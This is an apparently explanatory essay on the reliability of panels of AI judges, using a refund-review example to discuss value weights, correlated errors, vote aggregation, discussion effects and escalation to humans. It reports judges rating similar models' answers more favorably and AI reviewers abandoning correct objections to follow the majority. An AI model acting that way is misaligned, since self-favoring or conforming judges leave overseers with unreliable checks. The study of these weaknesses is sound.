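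Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, developed this test for AI judges that pick the better of two chatbot answers. They call the narrower qualities attributes, and they use logistic regression to estimate how much each one matters to a judge:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, for example +1 for A and −1 for B. Each w is the weight of that attribute, b is any general lean towards A, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. The regression finds the weights that best predict the judge's overall choices. These weights describe how the judge behaves, but its internal computation may be quite different.

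### Two sets of weights for one refund

For a refund, d can be +1 if granting it serves an aim, −1 if it works against the aim and 0 if it doesn't affect it. The formula then gives the probability that a reviewer accepts. Suppose all five reviewers agree that the late refund is compassionate and unequal. Three of them give compassion a weight of 2 and equal treatment a weight of 1, the other two do the reverse, and b is 0 for everyone.

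| Version of the case | Compassion | Equal treatment | Accepts, weights 2 and 1 | Accepts, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | 73% | 27% |
| Equally late customers also got refunds | +1 | +1 | 95% | 95% |
| The customer is not bereaved | 0 | −1 | 27% | 12% |

In the original case the sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, so the two groups usually vote differently. The other two rows are controlled reruns in which the operator edits the file so the aims no longer conflict. If different weights caused the split, the panel should mostly accept the refund in the second row and mostly reject it in the third.

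A mistake can produce the same vote as a difference in values. Suppose a reviewer that gives more weight to equal treatment overlooks the earlier refusals. It scores equal treatment as 0, its sum is 1, and it accepts the refund 73% of the time, just like a reviewer that puts compassion first. The error is visible in its answer to the question about equal treatment but not in its overall verdict.

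One refund isn't enough to estimate a reviewer's weights, because many different weights would produce the same verdict. But the regression needs only the reviewer's own answers, so the operator can run each reviewer on several hundred old refunds without asking a human to label them. Those refunds have to vary, because the regression can't separate compassion from equal treatment if every compassionate refund also treated customers unequally.

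### What 21 judges agreed on

Cao and colleagues had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 attributes. They selected 11,524 disputed pairs, on which at least a third of the models with a definite preference chose the less popular answer. They also gave a small set of cases to seven people.

| Comparisons | Agreement on the better answer | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
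| All pairs, 21 AI judges | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 11,524 disputed pairs, 21 AI judges | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 21 disputed cases, seven people | 57.6% | 92.8% |

The 49.8% agreement mostly reflects how the pairs were selected. When all 21 judges choose and 7 to 10 of them are in the minority, agreement has to fall between 48% and 53%. It is more informative that agreement on attributes dropped by only about four points. In one disputed pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 11–8 on which answer was better. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated A more insightful.

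However, the 84.3% is an average over attributes that differ greatly in importance. Among attributes with large weights, judges that chose different winners agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2%. Random guesses would agree 50% of the time. Final-answer correctness is usually a question of fact, so when two judges disagree about it, at least one is probably wrong. Part of the overall split was therefore due to reviewer error rather than different values.

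Better evidence for different weights comes from cases where two judges both gave clear answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. They still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of these disagreements could be noise, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that models often contradict themselves on such comparisons. Others could come from a quality that isn't among the 87 attributes.

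Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between judges' estimated weights. When Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from separate halves of the data, the results were very similar, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. The correlation was 0.575 when they used the same attribute judgments for every judge, so different perceptions of the answers don't explain why the weights differ.

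The formula assumes that a reviewer's weights stay the same from case to case. If a reviewer puts compassion first after a death but equal treatment first after a missed train, the regression will return average weights that fit neither case.

Once someone with authority has chosen between the aims, the operator can set the weights directly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and learned new weights from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. They also tried listing the six most important attributes in the prompt. For three of the four judges, this worked less well than reweighting the same six attributes, and for the fourth it worked about equally well. With the smallest model, the list improved accuracy but moved the weights further from the target. An instruction to "consider compassion and equal treatment"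 may therefore leave the reviewer to decide how much each counts.

Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral scenarios. The models often matched the majority verdict but gave different weight to reasons such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and what someone deserves. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Still, a panel that accepts one refund 5–0 for different reasons could split on another where those reasons conflict.

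### When more than one verdict is acceptable

A reviewer may also consider both verdicts defensible and pick one only because the answer format requires it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater can find more than one rating reasonable. They contrast a forced choice, in which the rater must select one option, with a response set, in which the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

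Forcing reviewers to choose one verdict can hide a large difference between panels. Two panels could both vote 3–2 on the late refund. On the first, all five reviewers might think either verdict is acceptable. The second might have a real conflict, with three reviewers who would only accept the refund and two who would only object to it.

Forced choices can also mislead an operator who is checking an AI judge against people. Suppose that when raters must pick one label, 20% of people call a comment toxic and 80% call it not toxic, and repeated runs of the judge give the same split. If 30% of the people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", then 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 44% of people find "toxic" reasonable. If the judge never accepts both labels, it finds "toxic" reasonable in only 20% of runs. A platform that removes comments when at least 40% of ratings accept "toxic" would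 then remove this one based on the human ratings but keep it based on the judge's.

Models do differ in this respect. When Guerdan and colleagues asked models about the fluency of summaries, the figure corresponding to the 30% in this example ranged from 10% to 53%. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by their method. They didn't have people's response sets, so they simulated a range of possibilities based on the models' behavior. The 31% is the worst result, and the loss may be smaller with real human raters.

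They first recommend telling raters how to resolve such cases, for instance with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, they recommend asking raters for every rating they find acceptable. When forced-choice labels already existed, collecting both forced-choice answers and all acceptable ratings on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. For a panel of AI reviewers, this takes one extra question per case: "Which of these verdicts could a reasonable reviewer defend?"

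### How pooled labels flatter AI judges

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat it as the correct answer. This can make AI judges look as good as people, or better, on cases that people disagree about. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for this in three sets of ratings of software work.

The usual comparison is unequal because it compares the judge with the median of people's ratings but compares the people with each other. If three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the median perfectly, while the people differ from each other by two to four points. A fairer method compares each person with the median of the others. He, Shan and colleagues did this for commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change in code. Six people had rated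 how well each message explained the reason for the change, and on half of the 400 messages their ratings were at least two points apart.

| Comparison on the 200 disputed messages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.63 |
| The six people with each other | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.23 or 0.24, depending on rounding, to 0.06, which isn't statistically significant. In a direct comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 keeps a small but significant lead.

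The other reason is how researchers select the disputed items. If they choose items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily show low agreement, and anyone else will look better by comparison. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 in judging whether the content was adequate. He, Shan and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted items as disputed when the other raters disagreed on them. That person also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, so GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence that it judges better than people.

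Over all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fairer human baseline, though the difference was not significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. These ratings concern software, but the same statistical problems can arise wherever people disagree, including on questions of value. If six of ten managers would accept the late refund and four would not, the pooled label is "accept". A panel that matches this label agrees with the majority, but that doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

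### Is it a value choice or an unclear rule?

A new rule can end a value dispute. If the head of customer policy writes "Bereaved customers may return items up to 30 days late", all five reviewers will probably accept a refund within that period. Adding a sentence about shipping also ended the dispute in case (a). The clarify-and-rerun test alone therefore can't distinguish an unclear rule from a value disagreement.

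The two sentences require different decisions from whoever writes them. For shipping, the rule's author may only need to remember what the limit was supposed to cover. For the late refund, the author has to decide that compassion matters more than equal treatment, and customers who were refused could reasonably object. The distinction therefore depends partly on who has the authority to decide. An engineer who maintains the reviewers' instructions could add the sentence about shipping after checking with the author, but would need approval from the head of policy to add the one about bereavement. Contradictory principles in a model specification also raise the question of who may rank them.

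This border isn't sharp. One could also call leaving shipping out of the limit a value choice, because it lets more money go out without a manager's approval. A company shouldn't expect software to draw the line from the text alone, but it can record in advance who has authority over each part of its rules.

Even a rule that ranks the aims can leave part of the dispute open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A definition can select emotional harm but still leave it vague how much of it justifies removing a post. The new refund rule has the same problem, since it doesn't say whether a customer who lost a close friend counts as bereaved. Reviewers may have to weigh compassion against equal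 treatment again to decide whether that customer qualifies.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate two kinds of uncertainty in groups of human raters. "Ambiguity" means that individual raters are unsure about an item, often because they lack context. "Disagreement" means that raters reach different judgments, even if each is certain. Chen and Zhang attribute disagreement to different perspectives combined with an underspecified task, so their measure doesn't separate differences in values from unclear rules. Their remedy for both is to have raters discuss the item and produce new guidelines.

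On the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% when raters judged how similar two words were, but only by 11.2% when they judged whether comments were toxic. Judgments of toxicity may depend more on values that a guideline doesn't settle, although two tasks are too few to establish this. Adding context to every item, whether or not anyone needed it, was the wrong remedy and increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%.

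### Should a reviewer have to pick a side?

If nobody has ranked the two aims, a reviewer that can answer only "accept" or "object" has to rank them itself. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that this hides a value choice. When a term or rule allows several legitimate readings, the model picks one, and its verdict looks like a neutral application of the rule. The paper calls this "normative smuggling". For example, a manager who asks a model for the most qualified applicant may take its answer as an objective assessment, although the model had to decide whether "qualified" meant productivity, leadership or working well with others.

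The paper applies this argument to the work of He and colleagues, whose judges often split over the rule about humanity's benefit. It takes those splits as a sign that the rule delegates a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Rewriting the rule until the models agree would treat that difference as noise. The paper argues that it might be more troubling if the models had all agreed from the start, because that would create a false impression that only one reading was correct.

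The paper makes a conceptual argument supported by examples and doesn't measure how much harm such choices do. It also accepts that models often have to settle on one reading to be useful.

He and colleagues are more concerned about arbitrary decisions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans be harmed. After receiving news of an epidemic lockdown, it locked a couple inside for their safety, then released them because keeping them there might do more harm. The couple could hardly have predicted either decision from the laws. He and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended rules can be useful when lawmakers can't foresee every case. But courts use precedents, a ranking of laws and appeals to limit how judges interpret such rules, while systems that train AI models on written principles have no comparable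 safeguards.

Consistency matters to customers too. If a refund depends on which model reviews the request, two bereaved customers with identical cases can get different answers, which serves neither compassion nor equal treatment.

The two positions are compatible once someone with authority has ranked the aims and published the ranking. Reviewers can then give firm, consistent verdicts, and customers know whose choice to challenge. The objection in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is strongest before the ranking is published, when verdicts are consistent only because the same model's preference decides every case.

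One practical compromise in the paper is a moderation system that runs each case under several paraphrases of the policy and sends cases with inconsistent verdicts to the people who write the policy. This system would miss a model that favors compassion under every wording. The attribute questions could still catch the case, because the reviewers would report that the refund serves one aim and works against the other. An operator could flag every case where the aims conflict and the rule doesn't rank them, even if the vote is 5–0.

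### Do the models' splits reflect human disagreement?

A 3–2 vote for a refund doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of reasonable people would favor it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a direct way to compare a single model's judgments with people's. The researchers ask the model about a moral dilemma once for each human judgment they have, then compare the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60 of 100 people accept an action and the model accepts it in 95 of 100 runs, the gap is 0.35. A company could compare its panel with a group of managers or customers in the same way.

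*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. When the models answered the questions, they often took a neutral position. When they judged two opposing answers, they usually picked a winner, although they could declare a tie. Depending on the model, the share of neutral responses fell by 79 to 96 percentage points on one set of controversial questions and by 34 to 69 points on moral dilemmas.

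A judge may pick a winner because the argument is better written, not because the judge takes a moral position. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. But on the questions with human answers, the more consistently a judge took one side, the less well it matched the divided human answers.

The tendency to take sides also seems to be a property of the model itself. In a further test, two models debated a question and a third judged the debate. How often the judge stayed neutral depended heavily on which model was judging and little on which models were debating.

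| Judge | Neutral verdicts, range across five debaters |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38% |
| GPT-4o | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65% |

The weights in *JudgeProfile* also suggest that training plays a large part. Google's Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma 4 31B, weighted instruction-following above correctness. This difference is unlikely to reflect two sections of the public, since both models come from the same developer.

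Nakamura and colleagues found that models split most on the same political texts that divided their human coders, so a split can help identify cases that people would also contest. But the number of models on each side is a much weaker guide to how many people would hold each view. If a company replaced two of its five refund reviewers with newer models, a 3–2 vote for the bereaved customer could become a 3–2 vote against, even if its managers and customers had not changed their views of what is fair.

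## How can one tell that a reviewer is simply wrong?

In case (d), the €140 refund has a manager's approval on record, but two of the five reviewers overlooked it. A program can settle this disagreement by searching the approval log for the order number.

The operator can prepare for such checks by asking each reviewer to quote the line its verdict depends on. The three reviewers that pass the refund should quote the approval. Software then searches the file for the quoted words and checks that the order number and amount match the refund. This catches invented quotations and approvals of other refunds. The two dissenters found no approval, so they have no line to quote. The operator can show them the approval and ask again. If they now pass the refund, their first verdict was a mistake. If they still object, perhaps because the manager wasn't authorized to approve refunds, the disagreement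 has another cause.

When a program searches for a manager's approval, finding it proves more than not finding it, because the manager may have written "go ahead" instead of the search term "approved". Similarly, one failed test shows that a program is faulty, provided the test is correct, but a program that passes may still fail on inputs nobody tried.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how much running a few tests adds to a panel of AI judges. Seven models judged 600 solutions to programming problems, and a full set of tests established which solutions were correct. The majority was right on 82.2% of all 600, but on only 65.3% of the 98 that split the panel 4–3. Shu then ran a fifth of the tests, as an operator with limited tests might, and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Accuracy on the 4–3 splits rose by an average of 5.8 points, which could still be chance.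 The majority verdict couldn't change on any other solution, because replacing one vote can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or more.

A check that settles the disputed fact should overrule the reviewers' vote. For example, a genuine log entry should overrule the reviewers that missed it, however many there are. A weak check should not overrule the vote. When Shu let partial tests overrule the panel after the judges had discussed the solutions, only a third of the changed verdicts were right.

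### Estimating reliability from many cases

Some verdicts leave nothing to look up, such as whether a support agent was rude. The operator can still consider how reliable each reviewer has been. With trusted verdicts on past cases, this only takes counting. Without them, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the reviewers' reliability and the correct verdicts together:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as provisionally correct.
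2. Count how often each reviewer reports a violation when the provisional verdict is "violation", and how often when it is "no violation".
3. Recalculate the probability of each verdict on each case, giving more weight to reviewers with better rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method keeps two rates per reviewer because a single accuracy figure can mislead. A reviewer that always reports a violation catches all the violations, but its reports carry no information.

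Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and reports a violation, while two others, each right 60% of the time, report none. Assume each is equally accurate on violations and proper refunds, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. The first reviewer's vote favors a violation by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1. Each opposing vote favors a proper refund by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1, and if their errors are independent, the two together favor it by 1.5² = 2.25 to 1. The odds of a violation are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so the lone reviewer is right with probability 0.8, even though a majority vote would side with the other two.

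If the two weaker reviewers always make the same errors, the second adds no information, and their votes together shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The odds that the stronger reviewer is right then rise to 6 to 1. If the weaker reviewers' errors have correlation r, both are right with probability 0.36 + 0.24r and both are wrong with probability 0.16 + 0.24r.

| Errors of the two weaker reviewers | Weight of their two votes | Probability that the lone reviewer is right |
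|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Identical | 1.50 | 0.86 |

Six independent reviewers of the weaker kind would together outweigh the better one, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. If the weaker reviewers all made identical errors, they would not outweigh the better one however many were added.

The result also depends on the even starting odds. If only one refund in 20 is a violation, the odds that the lone reviewer's report is right fall from 4 to 4/19, which is a probability of 17%.

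### When the method trusts the wrong reviewers

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the correct verdict. Two weak reviewers with the same blind spot violate that assumption. Because they often agree, the method can overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of a better reviewer that keeps contradicting them.

Kohli tried the method on nine models and four tasks. The table also gives the accuracy of a vote that weights each model by its accuracy on other cases with known answers, and the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicts if errors are independent.

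| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted using known answers | Best single model | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

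Weighting hardly helped, even with known answers. The models' accuracies on MNLI were fairly close, between 64% and 72%, so there was little to gain from favoring the better ones. Weighting is much more promising in the example with 90% and 60% reviewers. On three of the four tasks, the operator would have done better using the best model alone, but identifying that model requires trusted labels.

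### Item response theory

Dawid and Skene's method also treats all violations as equally easy to spot. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student, so failing an easy question counts for more than failing a hard one.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted it to AI judges that give scores. They put the text in the student's place and different wordings of the judge's prompt in the place of exam questions:

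probability of a score of at least k = σ(α(θ − βₖ))

Here θ is the quality of the text, βₖ is the threshold for score k, α is how sharply the scores respond to quality, and σ is the same function as in the formula for value weights. With α = 2, θ = 1 and a threshold of 0, the probability is σ(2) = 88%. If a reworded prompt makes the judge stricter and moves the threshold to 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1) = 73%, although the text hasn't changed.

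Choi and colleagues tested seven models as judges of summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. They used each original prompt and three versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge passed if its measurements varied by at most 10% between wordings and at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates came from real differences between texts rather than estimation error. No model passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of four qualities of summaries but failed on coherence, where its measurements varied by 29% between wordings.

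The results also suggest ways to make judges more reliable. More detailed instructions usually made them less sensitive to wording. For three qualities of dialogue, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised the reliability figure from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95.

None of this shows that a verdict is right. On images, the judges' reliability figures were 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the study, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that most measures of a language model's uncertainty can't detect an error the model repeats every time.

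### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from one leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

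Even independent reviewers would make the same mistake more often than random choice predicts, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure with the same form as kappa. It calculates expected agreement from the two models' accuracies, so two good models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

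Similar models also tend to approve each other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the judged model's accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

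Newer reviewers of a quite different design also share errors with language models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They gave three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the 84 cases that one decision model, Jev, got wrong most confidently. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's error. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same correct rating. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Using each company's more expensive model barely changed the result for Jev (94.8%).

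Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible verdicts. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 came from tasks with several human raters, and on 62 of those the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the models applied the criteria as written, and the remedy would be to rewrite the criteria.

Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

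k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models with a correlation of r = 0.391 on MNLI are worth 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such reviewers would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

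### Unanimous and wrong

If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all five are wrong on about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.03%). If they make identical errors, all five are wrong on one case in five. Either way, when all five are wrong the panel votes 5–0, so a system that escalates only disagreements does not send the case to a human.

In Kohli's MNLI results, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. They disagreed on the other 681, where the majority was wrong about 251 times. A system that escalated every disagreement would send 681 items to human reviewers and still miss 29 of the panel's 280 errors.

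"Wrong" here means contrary to the majority of 100 annotators, and on some items the minority may have had good reasons for their answer. But contested items don't explain all of the overlap, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

The share of hidden errors was larger in Shu's experiment, where tests decided what was correct. On 291 of the solutions, the majority of the seven judges was wrong 24 times before any discussion. Eight of those 24 verdicts were unanimous, so a system that looks only for splits would have missed a third of the errors.

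Adding another model is an unreliable way to catch errors that all the reviewers make, because the new model may well make them too. If all five refund reviewers skip attachments, a sixth could skip them too. Checking the approval log for every refund, even when the reviewers agree, would reveal the error, and a random audit of unanimous cases might as well.

### What votes can't reveal without trusted labels

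More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what an operator could learn from judges' scores alone, even with unlimited cases. The judges score the work of several "candidates", which in the refund example could be two support agents.

Suppose a reviewer reports violations in 30% of agent A's refunds and 20% of agent B's. We can't work out the true rates from these reports alone, because they don't show how often the reviewer misses violations or reports ones that didn't happen.

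| If the reviewer ... | Agent A's true rate | Agent B's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 30% | 20% |
| Catches 60% of violations and flags 10% of proper refunds | 40% | 20% |
| Catches every violation and flags 20% of proper refunds | 12.5% | 0% |

All three rows fit the reports equally well, so the operator can't tell how often either agent breaks the rule, but agent B does better in all three. Vossler and colleagues prove that with two possible verdicts, the ranking of the candidates is correct if the reviewer flags real violations more often than proper refunds and treats the agents alike. A reviewer doesn't treat them alike if it favors work by models similar to itself, a bias Goel and colleagues found.

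With three or more possible scores, even the ranking of the agents can be wrong. Suppose the reviewer labels 100 refunds from each agent as proper, a minor violation or a serious violation, and the company counts one point for each minor violation and two for each serious one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as proper, minor, serious | 48, 40, 12 | 64, 5, 31 |
| Points if the reports are right | 64 | 67 |
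| True numbers if the reviewer calls one proper refund in five serious | 60, 40, 0 | 80, 5, 15 |
| Points in that case | 40 | 35 |

Agent A looks better if the reports are right, and agent B is better if the reviewer has this particular fault. Adding reviewers doesn't settle which agent is better if the operator knows only how often each reviewer gives each score.

Dawid and Skene's method also uses which reviewers agree on which cases. To learn from this pattern, it has to assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, and the votes alone don't guarantee that they are. If three reviewers always vote one way on a type of refund and two always vote the other way, either group could be making a shared mistake.

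One can tell that a reviewer is wrong by checking its verdicts against trusted labels. In the example with three scores, someone could look up a sample of the refunds that the reviewer called serious and count how many were proper. Where no labels exist, Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judges' errors, varying them, and checking whether the ranking changes.

### Should the reviewers discuss the case?

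Discussion seems like a natural way to expose a reviewer's mistake. For example, if one reviewer points to the approval on page four, the two that missed it can correct themselves. But reviewers may defer to the majority instead of the evidence.

Shu's judges first voted without seeing each other's verdicts, then voted again after seeing the other six verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts on the 291 solutions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Excluding ties, 96.3% of the changed votes went towards the majority the judge had just seen. The panel was wrong on 24 solutions in the first vote and 22 after three rounds, but all 22 wrong verdicts were now unanimous. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had accepted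 the code.

To find out what had changed the judges' minds, Shu repeated the second vote under other conditions, on 280 solutions.

| What the judges received before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first blind vote) | 43% |
| A request to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
| The real verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

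Most of the agreement came from asking again, and the reasoning added only about four points. These solutions were easier than average, because Shu had to drop any that drew an unreadable reply from a judge, and those tended to be contested. One judge gave most of the unreadable replies, but the collapse was just as quick with that judge excluded.

When reviewers still disagree after discussion, the minority view is worth considering. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended in a 2–1 split on 686, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about one in four. Having GPT-4o read each debate and pick the winner worked less well than following the majority, because it overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times.

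A more cautious method was a small statistical classifier that used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority had kept its position, introduced new arguments or gained any support from the others. It made 39 correct changes and nine wrong ones, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points over all questions. This somewhat overstates the gain, because He, Qiao and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold for each dataset on the same cases they scored. With one threshold for all datasets, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

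The type of question made a large difference. On school mathematics, all 11 changes were correct, probably because a dissenter can point to the exact step where the others miscalculated. On common-sense questions, where several answers can be plausible, two of five changes were wrong. Discussion seems most useful when it turns up something anyone can check, and a direct check can then settle the disagreement.

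Shu recommends running such checks before the reviewers see each other's votes or reconsider their own. For refunds, the operator could save the blind votes, confirm that the quoted approval exists, and then show it to the dissenters without saying how many reviewers relied on it. Neither study tested this, but it hides the vote count that Shu's judges followed.

### Asking people to re-check their reasons

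Research on human annotation offers a way to identify errors without assuming that the minority is wrong. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and write a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and marked which reasons made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

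According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Annotators had to decide whether this supports the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected that reason. Two others answered that the text doesn't settle the question because it gives only the low end of the price, and they stood by that answer.

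| Labels kept | Different labels over the 500 pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own authors still accepted the reason | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 labels, so error had caused part of the disagreement. But an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues regard as valid variation. They count a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it rejects it. The stricter test in the last row gives higher agreement, but it lets other annotators reject a label that the original annotator would still defend.

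*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds of this dataset to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ, much as item response theory does for exams. *EVADE* (2025) replaces the annotators with language models that write and check the reasons. It needs less human work than the original procedure and predicts the spread of human labels better.

In case (d), the two dissenters should withdraw "there is no approval" when they re-check and read the line that the others quoted. In the late refund and shipping charge cases, both sides can keep their reasons because nobody has misread anything. Re-checking therefore separates errors from other disagreements, but it doesn't separate an unclear rule from a difference in values.

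AI reviewers may be less suited than people to being asked to reconsider. Shu's judges became nearly twice as likely to be unanimous when merely asked to look again, so a model may withdraw its reason without having found a mistake in it. The operator should ask the model which line of the file changed its verdict, then check that the line is there.

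## When is a verdict reliable enough to keep from a human?

An operator can settle some disputed refunds by checking an approval log. For the others, the operator must either accept the panel's verdict or send the case to a human. One approach is selective prediction, in which the operator accepts a model's verdict only on cases where the model is reliable enough and escalates the rest.

### Coverage and error rate

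*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of cases the model decides, and its selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 refunds, and the operator has accurately estimated the probability that each verdict is right.

| Probability that the verdict is right | Refunds | Errors | Coverage if the panel decides this row and those above | Error rate on the refunds it decides |
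|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 9 | 70% | 1.9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 90% | 3.7% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 100% | 7.3% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for any coverage, the error rate is lowest when the model decides the cases with the lowest risk of error. A single threshold is therefore enough if the operator can rank cases by their true risk.

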